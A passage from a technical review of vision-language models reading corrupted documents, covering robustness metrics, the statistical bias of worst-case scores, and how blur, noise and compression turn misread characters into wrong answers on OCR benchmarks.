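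RAS starts from the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Uncertainty, *S*, is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means that all options are equally likely. Calibration error, *C*, is the gap between the model's highest probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Δ*S* and Δ*C* are the changes from the clean to the corrupted image:

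RAS = −Δ*C* − [Δ*C*]₊ [−Δ*S*]₊ − [Δ*S*]₊ [−Δ*C*]₊

where [*x*]₊ is *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises a model that becomes more certain while its calibration gets worse. The third penalises one that becomes less certain while its calibration improves.

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the correct one of four options on the clean image, but 70% to a wrong option on the corrupted image. Its calibration error rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and its uncertainty also rises, so RAS is −0.60. If it instead assigns 95% to the wrong option, calibration error rises by 0.85, uncertainty falls by 0.13, and RAS is −0.96. Both cases lower accuracy by the same amount, one correct answer.

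In Sui and colleagues' results, RAS and the change in accuracy rank the models similarly. Eight of the 13 models have the same rank on both measures, and the rank correlation is 0.96. The researchers argue that the two measures are not highly consistent, citing Falcon2-VLM, which lost less accuracy than mPLUG-Owl3 (4.0 points against 4.9) but had the worse RAS. RAS therefore adds little to a ranking, but it can help to interpret a surprising result. Idefics3, for example, improved from 56.0% to 56.7% under light spatter. RAS was negative in every case where mild damage raised accuracy, which suggests that the gains were accidental.

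RAS requires a fixed list of options with a probability for each, so in document reading it cannot score a free-text answer such as the total on a receipt. Testers also cannot calculate it for a commercial model whose provider does not disclose the probabilities.

### Turning ratios back into accuracy

On OCR2.0 (charts, tables and geometry diagrams), the pipeline of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and GPT-5.1 has both the highest RCR (0.982) and the lowest CRI (0.593).

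The pipeline correctly answers only 87 of the 330 questions (26.36%) when the images are clean. Its RCR is high because corruption loses it fewer than two of those 87 on average. Its CRI is low because it answers only 70 questions (21%) correctly in its worst condition. Many of the other questions were probably out of reach even with clean images, because they depend on bar heights or shapes that a transcript omits, so the language model never received the information that corruption could remove.

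Multiplying a ratio by clean accuracy converts it back to an absolute figure that a user can judge. The next table shows the results for two stronger systems on OCR2.0.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.18% (258 of 330) | 71.52% (236 of 330) |
| RCR | 0.892 | 0.980 |
| Clean accuracy × RCR | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| WCR | 0.624 | 0.860 |
| Accuracy in the worst condition | 48.8% (161 of 330) | 61.5% (203 of 330) |

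Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking give almost the same number of correct answers in the average condition, even though Gemini-3-Flash has a clearly better RCR. This is because Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores higher on undamaged images but loses more when they are damaged. In the worst condition, the two models differ by 42 correct answers. The choice between them therefore depends on how often a user's images resemble that condition, which none of these ratios measures.

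The less useful model can have the better ratio. On OCR1.0, the mostly textual part of the benchmark, GPT-5.1 has an RCR of 0.986 and GPT-5.2 has 0.911. Yet GPT-5.2 correctly answers about 68% of questions about corrupted images on average, compared with 60% for GPT-5.1. Even in its worst condition, GPT-5.2 is about as accurate as GPT-5.1 is on average.

### The worst of fifteen results

Another weakness of WCR is that it tends to overstate the true loss, because it depends on the lowest of 15 measured accuracies. Each measurement is partly affected by chance, and the lowest is likely to be one that came out too low.

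Take a model that answers half of the 330 questions correctly on clean images, and suppose that corruption does it no real harm. In each condition, 5% of all its answers flip from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, at random. Its expected score is still 165. Each of the 165 right answers has a 10% chance of flipping, and so does each of the 165 wrong ones, so the standard deviation of the score is:

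√(165 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 165 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 5.45 questions

The lowest of 15 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.74 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is about 9.5 questions:

expected WCR ≈ (165 − 9.5) / 165 ≈ 0.94

The model appears to lose 6% of its accuracy in the worst case, although its true loss is zero. For the 80 geometry questions alone, the same flips would give an expected WCR of about 0.88. With 330 questions and the 133 conditions used in VLM-RobustBench, it would be about 0.91. A WCR from a test with fewer questions or more conditions is therefore not comparable with one from OCR-Robust.

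Assuming independence probably exaggerates the effect. Three severities of the same blur are likely to disturb some of the same answers, so there are fewer independent chances of an unlucky score. The flips may also concentrate on questions the model is unsure about. If the model had an even chance of answering each of a fifth of the questions correctly, and its other answers never changed, the overall flip rate would be the same but the expected WCR would be 0.96.

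The cap in RCR causes a smaller bias of the same kind, because it lowers chance results above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. In the example with 330 questions, the expected RCR would be about 0.987 instead of 1.

Answers do flip at roughly this rate. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) changed images in ways that should not affect the answer and counted how often it changed. In one test, they shifted the image sideways by up to 16 pixels and moved the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. They turned off random sampling for most tests so that the same input would produce the same answer. The table shows the results for sideways shifts.

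| Model | Benchmark | Answers changed per shift | Questions with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DocVQA (documents) | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TextVQA (scene text) | 12% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | NaturalBench (photographs) | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | NaturalBench (photographs) | 7% | 17% |

A shift moves each letter to a different position on the vision encoder's grid of patches, which may be enough to change a close decision. The 10% total in the worked example is within the range of these results, though perhaps a little high for documents. The table includes changes from one wrong answer to another and some changes in wording, neither of which would affect accuracy. The models are also older than those in OCR-Robust, and newer ones may be more stable.

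Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that unstable answers are less likely to be correct. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those where no change to the image altered its answer. This supports the idea that flips concentrate on questions where the model is uncertain.

Running the same test several times would miss much of this instability. *DocIntent* repeated its WildDoc evaluation three times, and Qwen3.5-9B's average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. A model can give nearly the same answers each time it sees identical images, yet change some answers when an image shifts by a few pixels. A better check is to test several harmless changes, such as small shifts, and measure the lowest score among them. Another is to identify the worst condition using half of the questions, then measure the model's accuracy under that condition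 on the other half.

The largest losses in OCR-Robust are too large to be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's WCR of 0.624 on OCR2.0 is far below what random flips would produce. But the difference between Gemini-3-Flash with thinking mode (0.870) and without it (0.860) is too small to mean much.

### Correct answers that do not need the image

Retention can also be high because the model did not need the image. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of OCR-Robust questions correctly from the text alone. About 36% of those correct answers were to mathematics problems that gave the numbers in the question. In OCR2.0, about 51% were to geometry problems that stated their conditions in the text.

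Combined with the estimates of suspected contamination, these shares imply that GPT-5.4 answered about a fifth of OCR1.0 and a tenth of OCR2.0 without an image. A tenth of OCR2.0 is about 33 questions, and the PaddleOCR pipeline answers only 87 correctly in total. If GPT-5.1 can also answer those 33 from the question text alone, image corruption could not have affected more than a third of the pipeline's correct answers.

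A tester who knows a model's accuracy without images can correct for it:

retention of image-dependent accuracy = (corrupted accuracy − no-image accuracy) / (clean accuracy − no-image accuracy)

Suppose a model scores 70% on clean images, 56% on corrupted ones and 17% with no image. Its ordinary retention is 56 / 70 = 0.80. Subtracting the no-image score from both figures gives its retention of image-dependent accuracy, 39 / 53 = 0.74. This correction assumes that the questions a model answers correctly without an image are also answered correctly when the image is damaged. It also requires a no-image score for each model, and Cheng and colleagues give one only for GPT-5.4, which is not among the 18 systems in their main comparison.

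Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three open models on progressively blurred images, using 42,078 questions from 12 general benchmarks. Each image appeared at eight levels, from no blur to a Gaussian blur with a kernel of 61 × 61 pixels, which makes even the outlines of objects indistinguishable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it was the same at every level, to exclude answers that changed and later returned to the original by luck.

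At the strongest blur, an average of 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers across the benchmarks had never changed, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B. Many of the unchanged answers were correct. On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph, one model's overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of its unchanged answers were correct.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models without an image. The table gives accuracy over all the questions, and retention is calculated from that accuracy.

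| Model | Clean | Strongest blur | No image | Retention under strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 0.64 |

LLaVA has the highest retention, but it reads blurred images no better than the other two models. With blur, all three fall to about the accuracy they reach with no image, and LLaVA falls least because its accuracy on clean images was already closest to that level. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does slightly worse with the blurred image than with no image, so a damaged image can also mislead a model.

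A model may give the same answer after an image is blurred because the question depends on something that survives the blur, such as a large patch of colour, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the image. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues ruled out that explanation by editing images so that the correct answer changed. Each of their 197 pairs had a normal image and an edited one, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only six of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it repeated the original number for the edited image.

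The true count in the edited image was often present in the model's internal state. Zhou and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict the count from the language model's internal state after each layer. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer had assigned the true count a probability above 50%. The final layers then shifted the prediction to the familiar number.

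In an OCR reasoning example from MMStar, one of the 12 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to read values from an image and find the difference between them. As the blur increased, the values it reported changed, but it used them to justify the same correct difference every time. A test that scores only the final answer would record perfect retention, even though the model had failed to read the values correctly.

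The 12 benchmarks are not document collections, and most of their questions offer a short list of possible answers, so the answers are easier to guess than the total on a receipt. Guessing also affects comparisons between models in Bench-C, where Emu3-Chat falls from 35.2% to 31.1%, a retention of 0.88, and Qwen2.5-VL falls from 66.7% to 55.2%, a retention of 0.83. If random guessing scores 25%, subtracting that from each score lowers retention to 0.60 for Emu3-Chat and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL, which reverses their order.

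### Uncertainty in the published scores

Cheng and colleagues also bootstrap the scores of ten models to estimate their uncertainty, and report the range that contains 95% of the resampled results. For GPT-5.2 on OCR1.0, that range is 70.6% to 78.9% for clean accuracy and 0.745 to 0.841 for WCR. Intervals this wide overlap for many pairs of models, though overlap alone does not show that two models are equal.

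Some of the intervals conflict with the definition of RCR. Each retention is capped at 1, so RCR cannot exceed 1, but the interval for GPT-5.1 on OCR1.0 runs from 0.948 to 1.028. The bootstrap calculation must have left out the cap.

The main results probably leave out the cap as well, at least in one case. Gemini-3-Flash with thinking mode has a WCR of 0.932 on OCR1.0. Even if it lost nothing in the other 14 conditions, its capped RCR could be at most (14 + 0.932) / 15 = 0.995. The published value is 0.998. The difference is tiny, but gains under some corruptions may have offset losses under others, which the cap was meant to prevent.

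The intervals for OCR2.0 also look too narrow. With 330 questions and an accuracy near 50%, simple resampling gives a margin of about 5.4 percentage points either way, but the published interval for Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.9% to 52.9%, has a margin of 3.5 points. Resampling charts, tables and geometry separately could narrow the margin somewhat, but Cheng and colleagues do not mention doing so. Small differences between models on OCR2.0 are therefore less certain than the intervals make them appear.

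### What a sound report contains

A reader can check for most of these problems if a study of corrupted documents reports the following:

- Clean accuracy and accuracy under corruption, with the number of questions. Retention belongs beside them, not in their place.
- Results for every condition. A company that scans invoices indoors can then ignore snow, and a reader can see whether a low WCR comes from one bad result or from a steady decline as severity rises.
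- Confidence intervals from resamples that keep all versions of a question together. If several questions share a page, the resampling should draw whole documents, as *RealDocBench* (2026), a benchmark of mortgage, finance and other regulated documents, does.
- Each model's accuracy with no image, under the same prompt and scoring rule.

Studies that score the transcription itself need other measures, such as the median character error rate and the share of pages that the model completely fails to read.

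## How blur, noise and compression cause misreading

A model can recognise a letter only if the letter's strokes differ in brightness from the gaps around them. Blur reduces that difference, noise hides it, and heavy compression adds false detail beside the strokes. When too little of the difference remains visible, a model may output the wrong character or even text that is not on the page.

### How strokes lose their contrast

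A row of pixels through fine print might cross black strokes two pixels wide, separated by white gaps of the same width. If black is 0 and white is 1, the contrast between stroke and gap is 1. A five-pixel motion blur along the row, the weakest in OCR-Robust, replaces each value with the average of five neighbouring ones. Any five consecutive pixels in this pattern include two or three white ones, so every value becomes 0.4 or 0.6, and the contrast falls to 20% of its original level.

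The remaining contrast is also reversed. Five pixels centred on a stroke pixel include three white ones, and five centred on a gap pixel include only two, so the strokes end up lighter than the gaps. Averaging over three pixels would have kept a third of the contrast, with the strokes still darker, and averaging over four would have turned the row an even grey. A longer blur can therefore bring back a faint pattern that a shorter one had erased, but with light and dark swapped.

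The same blur barely affects a heading with strokes 20 pixels wide. Near the centre of a stroke, all five pixels being averaged are black, so the result is still 0 and the contrast is unchanged. Only the pixels next to the edges turn grey.

Noise does more harm once blur has lowered the contrast, although noise itself leaves the average contrast unchanged. Suppose a program labels each pixel as stroke or gap by whether its brightness is above or below the midpoint between the two. At full contrast, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, YAMLE's mildest setting, almost never pushes a pixel across the midpoint. At a contrast of 0.2, the same noise mislabels 11% of pixels. At full contrast, only YAMLE's strongest setting, 0.38, mislabels a similar share (9%).

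A vision encoder combines information from many pixels, which helps it more against noise than against blur. Random errors along a stroke 20 pixels long partly cancel out, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.085, compared with 0.38 for a single pixel. Averaging cannot undo blur, because blur reduces the contrast of all the pixels along the stroke.

### Small print and the token budget

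Shrinking an image also averages its pixels. In the simplest method, halving the size replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its mean. If the blocks line up with the strokes in the example, the smaller image has crisp one-pixel strokes and gaps. If they are off by one pixel, every block is half black and half white, so the pattern becomes an even grey. Practical methods blend more smoothly, but print this fine is at the limit of what a half-size image can represent, so a tiny shift can determine whether a stroke remains visible. This may be one reason some answers changed when Rosenfeld and colleagues moved an image sideways.

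The number of visual tokens also limits how much a model can read. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) measures how much text a transcription model of the same name can recover from very few tokens. The model divides a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches and compresses these into 256 tokens. Each token covers 64 × 64 pixels, four times the area of a Qwen3-VL token. This compression happens inside the model, unlike file compression such as JPEG, which alters the image before the model receives it.

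The transcription was at least 96% correct when a page had 9 to 10 text tokens for every visual token, about 90% correct at 10 to 12, and about 60% correct at 20.

DeepSeek-OCR reaches its lowest token counts by shrinking the page, to 640 × 640 pixels for 100 tokens and 512 × 512 for 64. On an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, 12-point characters would be about 6 pixels high after shrinking to 640 × 640 and 5 after shrinking to 512 × 512. Vohra and Xu's models needed a character height of up to 6 pixels to read half of their crisp printed codes, so a page at either size has almost no margin for blur.

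Small symbols are especially at risk when a model has too few visual tokens. Huang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Carry the Fine Print*, point out that methods for discarding tokens can favour whatever stands out, such as a heading. A decimal point is tiny but can change a number tenfold. Identical digits in two table cells may look redundant, although the transcript needs both. The researchers used several methods to halve the visual tokens of another transcription model, OvisOCR2, and tested it on 1,651 pages. The text error in the table is the edit distance divided by the text length.

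| Visual tokens | Overall score | Text error | Pages that hit the output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.1 | 0.025 | 10 |
| Half, Huang and colleagues' method | 95.4 | 0.027 | 15 |
| Half, by shrinking the page | 94.8 | 0.034 | 29 |
| Half, RTPrune | 73.1 | 0.436 | 347 |

RTPrune, a method designed for DeepSeek-OCR, keeps the same number of tokens as Huang and colleagues' method but loses far more text, so the loss depends on what the remaining tokens contain as well as how many there are. With the best method, most of the remaining loss was in formulas and tables.

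### Isolated characters and text in photographs

Ordinary text lets a model guess an unclear letter from its neighbours. *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (Inoue, 2025) removed that help by testing models on 100 single kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. Each was shown at four sizes, corresponding to 10-point type scanned at different resolutions. In March 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were about as accurate as Microsoft's conventional Azure OCR service at 300 pixels per inch (ppi), where a character is about 40 pixels wide. Below 150 ppi, or 20 pixels, both were less accurate than Azure.

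Part of this gap may come from how each system handles tiny images. The smallest character images were 10 × 10 pixels, which is smaller than a single Qwen3-VL patch. Azure requires at least 50 × 50 pixels, so Inoue added padding for it. GPT-4o also made errors that low resolution doesn't explain. It misread 19 of the 100 characters at every size, so its accuracy was at most 81% even on the sharpest images.

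*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of 19 image corruptions, each at five severities, on one older open model, LLaVA-1.5. The researchers applied them to the images for 5,000 questions from TextVQA, which asks about signs, labels and other text in photographs. The model answered 57.5% of the questions correctly on clean images.

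At the highest severity, accuracy fell to about 45% under zoom blur and pixelation, 50% under defocus blur, and 53% under Gaussian and impulse noise. It was 56% under glass blur, although the paper's overall analysis lists glass blur among the most damaging types. Snow was the most damaging weather effect.

Usama and colleagues explain their results in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that form the layout to fine ones that form sharp edges. They argue that vision encoders rely mainly on the broad patterns because attention, which mixes information between patches, acts like an average. If so, removing fine patterns should do little harm, and adding new ones, as impulse noise does, should do more harm.

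They do not measure these frequencies inside the model, and the theory fits their text results poorly. Defocus blur removes only fine patterns, yet it reduced accuracy more than impulse noise did. A simpler explanation is that the damage depends on the size of the letters. The strokes in the earlier example repeat every four pixels, so a corruption that removes patterns at that spacing makes the letters unreadable, regardless of what else in the image it preserves.

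Blur also hurt newer models more than noise did in Cheng and colleagues' 2026 pilot, although the way the pilot matched the severity of blur and noise probably made noise look milder.

### When a transcription runs away

Some failures are much larger than a misread letter. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) tested OCR systems on 100 sentences in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, set in 40-pixel type. Singh damaged each image in three ways: Gaussian blur, noise on 6% of the pixels, and shrinking to 45% of the original size before enlarging again. The table gives the corpus CER, the total number of character edits divided by the total length of the true text.

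| System | Clean | Noise | Low resolution | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.44% | 1.32% | 1.62% | 1.56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.35% | 2.42% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| EasyOCR (conventional OCR) | 2.82% | 2.97% | 3.07% | 3.05% |
| Unlimited-OCR | 3.20% | 4.17% | 4.49% | 6.14% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 3.58% | 3.43% | 51.9% | 111.8% |
| olmOCR-7B | 3.92% | 3.23% | 3.43% | 3.37% |

The large type helps to explain why EasyOCR and the Qwen models barely changed. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of a wave pattern that repeats every *P* pixels by

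exp(−2π²σ² / *P*²)

The study is weak evidence about small print, which loses much more contrast under the same blur. The strongest blur in the study has a σ of 1.8. Under this blur, detail that repeats every 10 pixels, a quarter of the type size, keeps 53% of its contrast. In type half as large, the same detail would repeat every 5 pixels and keep only 8%.

DeepSeek-OCR transcribed most of the blurred sentences well, with a median CER of 1.5%, the lowest of any system. Its CER was above 50% on only two of the 100 sentences, where it began to repeat itself and did not stop in time. One output was 71.6 times as long as the true text. These two failures raised its overall CER to 111.8%.

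That one output accounts for nearly all of the mean CER. Correcting it takes at least 70.6 deletions for every true character, so its CER is at least 7,060%. Averaged over 100 sentences, it contributes at least 70.6 of the 73.7 percentage points in the mean CER per sentence. The other 99 sentences, including the second failure, average at most 3.1%. The corpus CER is even higher than the mean, probably because the runaway sentence was longer than most.

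Singh therefore recommends reporting the median along with the catastrophic rate, the share of samples with a CER above 50%. The median shows how much correction a typical page needs, and the catastrophic rate shows how many pages someone has to transcribe again. On 300 real scans of words and short phrases, Mistral OCR and GPT-5.5 had similar catastrophic rates (8.0% and 7.7%), but their median CERs were 0% and 12.5%. Their mean CERs, 90.7% for Mistral OCR and 18.4% for GPT-5.5, would have made Mistral OCR look worse.

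Estimating how often a model fails catastrophically takes many samples. DeepSeek-OCR's two failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so Singh's sample is too small to show that it fails more often than Unlimited-OCR, which had one failure under the same blur.

The loops probably arise because each new token depends on the text so far. After a model has written the same phrase several times, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation, and a blurred image provides little evidence against it. Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since far more pages ran to the output limit when RTPrune discarded half of the visual tokens. Unlimited-OCR has a rule against repeating sequences, and its longest output under blur was only 3.8 times the length of the true text. Runaway outputs are easy to detect by their length, unlike a single wrong digit.

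### Less familiar scripts

Capping each sample's CER at 100% also limits the influence of runaway outputs. With this cap, DeepSeek-OCR's mean CER under blur would have been about 4% at most. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, April 2026), which tests models on 158 scripts, uses the same cap. Its main measure is the share of sentences that a model transcribes with a CER of 5% or less.

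The study groups scripts by how common they are on the web and compares clean images with imitations of old documents. The imitations combine faded and broken ink, warping, noise, reduced resolution, JPEG compression and a skewed perspective, so the results cannot show which of these caused the misreading.

On the Latin script, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its clean score and olmOCR-2 lost 19.7%. Applying these losses to their main benchmark scores, 83.2% for GPT-4.1 and 90.5% for olmOCR-2, gives about 72% and 73%. GPT-4.1's smaller relative loss therefore does not make it more accurate on damaged pages.

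The models lost more percentage points on nine moderately common scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Thai, than on common scripts, even though they started with lower scores on clean images. On the remaining 148 scripts, scores could not fall far because even the best model transcribed only 7.7% of sentences well, but the relative loss was still greater than on common scripts.

Kargaran and colleagues suggest that models cope worse with damage in scripts they have seen less often. Letter shapes may also contribute. Arabic, for example, has many letters that look alike, so the same damage could make more of them indistinguishable.

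### What JPEG does to letters

Strong JPEG compression tends to remove the finest wave patterns in each block of 8 × 8 pixels. For example, a row of eight pixels with a two-pixel stroke in the middle is the sum of an even tone and three wave patterns. The table gives the darkness of each pixel after the finest patterns are gone, with values below zero shown as white.

| Version | Darkness of the eight pixels (%) |
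|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| Without the finest pattern | 7, 0, 18, 93, 93, 18, 0, 7 |
| Without the two finest patterns | 0, 7, 43, 68, 68, 43, 7, 0 |

Without the finest pattern, the stroke is still clear but has pale grey ripples beside it, an effect called ringing. Without the two finest, the stroke looks blurred. JPEG also rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks may no longer match in tone where they meet. This effect, called blocking, can create a false edge through a letter that spans two blocks. Ringing and blocking are probably worst in small print, where a ripple can fill the gap inside an "e" or an "a".

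The available tests suggest that moderate JPEG compression does little harm. Usama and colleagues found only a small loss on TextVQA, and Saxena and colleagues found similarly small losses for newer models on MMBench.

Some models barely detect the compression. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed 20 models an original image alongside a damaged copy and asked whether they could see a difference. Twelve people took a similar test. The table gives the average point at which each first detected the damage. Stronger damage means a lower JPEG quality but a higher blur level.

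| Viewer | JPEG quality (out of 100) | Blur level (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 1.27 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4 | 2.87 |

GPT-4o detected JPEG compression at milder levels than people did, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed it until the image was close to the lowest possible quality. All of them detected even slight blur. The experiment did not test reading, and a model that fails to detect compression may still misread compressed text.

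In *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that models could still read large type in compressed images but became much worse at counting objects. In one example, a model read the word "AI" and recognised strawberries but miscounted them.

To find out why, they compared the features that CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, computed from original and compressed images. The features were similar in the early and middle layers, diverged sharply where the deeper layers begin to combine local detail with overall meaning, and then became more similar again. Reading small figures in a table may be more like counting than like reading large type, because it also depends on combining fine detail with position. They compressed the images with ELIC, a neural network whose errors may differ from those of JPEG.

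None of these studies measures the effect of JPEG compression alone on questions about documents. OCR-Robust leaves it out, TextVQA consists of photographs, and GlotOCR Bench combines JPEG compression with other damage. The small losses reported so far are therefore not good evidence that a model can safely read a heavily compressed receipt.

### Likely text in place of unclear text

When a character is unclear, a VLM's reading depends on language as well as on the image. In effect, the model weighs how well each possible text matches the pixels against how likely that text is to occur:

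P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

Blur makes the first factor nearly equal for characters of similar shape, so the second has more influence on the result.

The language model's use of context usually helps with words. If blur hides the third letter of BREAD on a supermarket receipt, the only common words that fit are BREAD and BROAD, and the other groceries make BREAD far more likely. But if blur hides the 3 in the yoghurt's price of 2.35, ten prices from 2.05 to 2.95 fit, and little in the context makes any one of them more likely.

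Learned language patterns can also lead a model to misread an amount. Suppose a price is 2.98, and the visual evidence for the faint last digit favours 8 over 9 by 2 to 1. If the model has learned that prices ending in .99 are five times as common as those ending in .98, the combined odds are 5 to 2 in favour of 2.99, so the model would give the wrong price a probability of 71%. It can misread a date in the same way if a neighbouring year is more common. In a random order code, every character is equally likely, so context cannot correct a misreading.

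Some of GPT-4o's errors in the kanji test may be such substitutions. It read 丼 (a bowl of rice) as the simpler character 井 (a well), although Inoue notes that a person would be unlikely to confuse them. The characters were shown alone, so a surrounding sentence cannot explain the error, but how often each character appears in the training data may.

More direct evidence comes from Kargaran and colleagues, who told GPT-4.1 the language and script of each text and gave it a sorted list of the characters in the image. For Chinese script, the share of well-transcribed sentences rose by more than 20 percentage points. They attribute the improvement to the list ruling out common characters that the model had been writing in place of rarer look-alikes. The hints made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts tested, mostly because GPT-4.1 could not read them.

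A model may replace the whole text when the script is unfamiliar. For instance, some models write Devanagari when given Gujarati. Averaged over scripts and models, 68% of outputs were in the wrong script and only 6% were blank. Wrong-script outputs can look fluent, so a user who cannot read the original sees no sign of the error in the transcript.

Inoue warns that context can make a model's character recognition look better than it is, and suggests special preprocessing or a dedicated recognition model for text such as ID numbers and monetary amounts. For example, a hypothetical page has 1,000 characters, including 100 in amounts, dates and codes. Blur makes 30 characters unreadable, 27 in words and three in numbers. If the model uses context to correct every word but none of the numbers, the CER falls from 3% to 0.3%, but up to three amounts are still wrong.

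## How a misread character becomes a wrong answer

A misread digit changes an answer only if the answer depends on it. Suppose the bottom of the supermarket receipt is missing, leaving the shop's name and three items: milk at 1.89, yoghurt at 2.35 and bread at 2.49. Blur makes a model read the yoghurt's price as 2.85.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer after the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Which shop is this? | The shop's name | Unchanged |
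| What did the bread cost? | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Did the shopping cost more than 6.00? | Yes | Yes |
| What was the total? | 6.73 | 7.23 |
| How much change was due from 10.00? | 3.27 | 2.77 |
| Which item cost the most? | Bread | Yoghurt |

In the last three rows, the model adds, subtracts and compares correctly, but one of its inputs is wrong. Misreading the price as 2.36 would change the total by only 0.01, and misreading it as 8.35 would change the total by 6.00, but exact match gives no credit for either total. With the smaller error, the model would still answer the question about the most expensive item correctly.

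*Reasoning-OCR* (2025), a benchmark of logical questions about text in images, includes a case in which a model misread 28.88 in small text as 28.86. The paper lists three other common errors, which can occur even when the model reads every character correctly: picking the wrong object in the image, misunderstanding the question and drawing a wrong conclusion.

### How reading errors multiply

Many questions need several fields, such as prices or dates. Suppose a model reads each field correctly with probability *p*, and that misreading one field doesn't affect its chance of misreading another. It then reads all *n* fields correctly with probability

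*P*(all correct) = *p*ⁿ

The table shows the effect of damage that lowers *p* from 99% to 95%.

| Fields needed | Clean page | Damaged page | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 0.92 |
| 6 | 94% | 74% | 0.78 |
| 12 | 89% | 54% | 0.61 |

A loss of four points per field becomes a loss of about 20 points on a question that needs six fields. Retention can therefore differ widely between two benchmarks with equally legible images if the questions in one require longer sums. A small rise in CER can cause such a loss. For fields with four characters, such as the price 2.35, a rise from about 0.25% to 1.3% is enough if character errors are also independent.

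Errors are rarely independent in practice, because blur usually covers a whole page and some pages have smaller print than others. Suppose a model reads 99% of fields correctly on nine pages out of ten but only 59% on the tenth. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its chance of reading six fields on the same page correctly is 85%, compared with 74% if errors were independent. At 95% accuracy per field, that chance can be as low as 70%, if no set of six contains more than one error, or as high as 95%, if the six fields are always all right or all wrong.

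### When the page contains a check

If the bottom of the receipt is intact and shows the total of 6.73, the model can look up the answer to the question about the total. It then needs to read one field instead of three, which raises the chance of a correct reading on the damaged page from 86% to 95%.

A printed total can also help a model recover a price. If a stain hides the yoghurt's price, the model can calculate it as 6.73 − 1.89 − 2.49 = 2.35, provided it reads the other three amounts correctly.

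A misread price is harder to repair than a missing one, because the text doesn't show which price is wrong. With the yoghurt at 2.85, the items add up to 7.23, which is 0.50 more than the printed total. Changing an 8 to a 3 in either the yoghurt price (to 2.35) or the milk price (to 1.39) would remove the difference. Unlike the language model in a pipeline, an end-to-end VLM could compare the two digits in the image.

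A subtotal for the dairy products would not show which price was misread either, because it covers both items. A line reading "5 × 0.47" beside the yoghurt would, because that comes to 2.35. Two errors can also cancel out. If the model reads the milk as 1.39 and the yoghurt as 2.85, the items still add up to the printed total, so the check doesn't detect either error.

### Pipelines and end-to-end models

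*OCR-Reasoning Benchmark* gives examples in its appendix of transcription errors that led to wrong answers, and reports that language models generally struggle when the transcript contains errors. Cheng and colleagues tested whether separating reading from reasoning makes a system more robust. They paired PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash in thinking mode, and also tested both language models directly on the images. WCR is accuracy in the worst condition divided by accuracy on clean images.

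| System | OCR1.0 clean | OCR1.0 WCR | OCR1.0 worst condition | OCR2.0 clean | OCR2.0 WCR | OCR2.0 worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR + GPT-5.1 | 52.90% | 0.753 | 39.8% | 26.36% | 0.805 | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.1, end-to-end | 60.58% | 0.882 | 53.4% | 49.70% | 0.762 | 37.9% |
| PaddleOCR + Gemini-3-Flash | 65.15% | 0.796 | 51.9% | 48.79% | 0.665 | 32.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, end-to-end | 79.05% | 0.932 | 73.7% | 69.70% | 0.870 | 60.6% |

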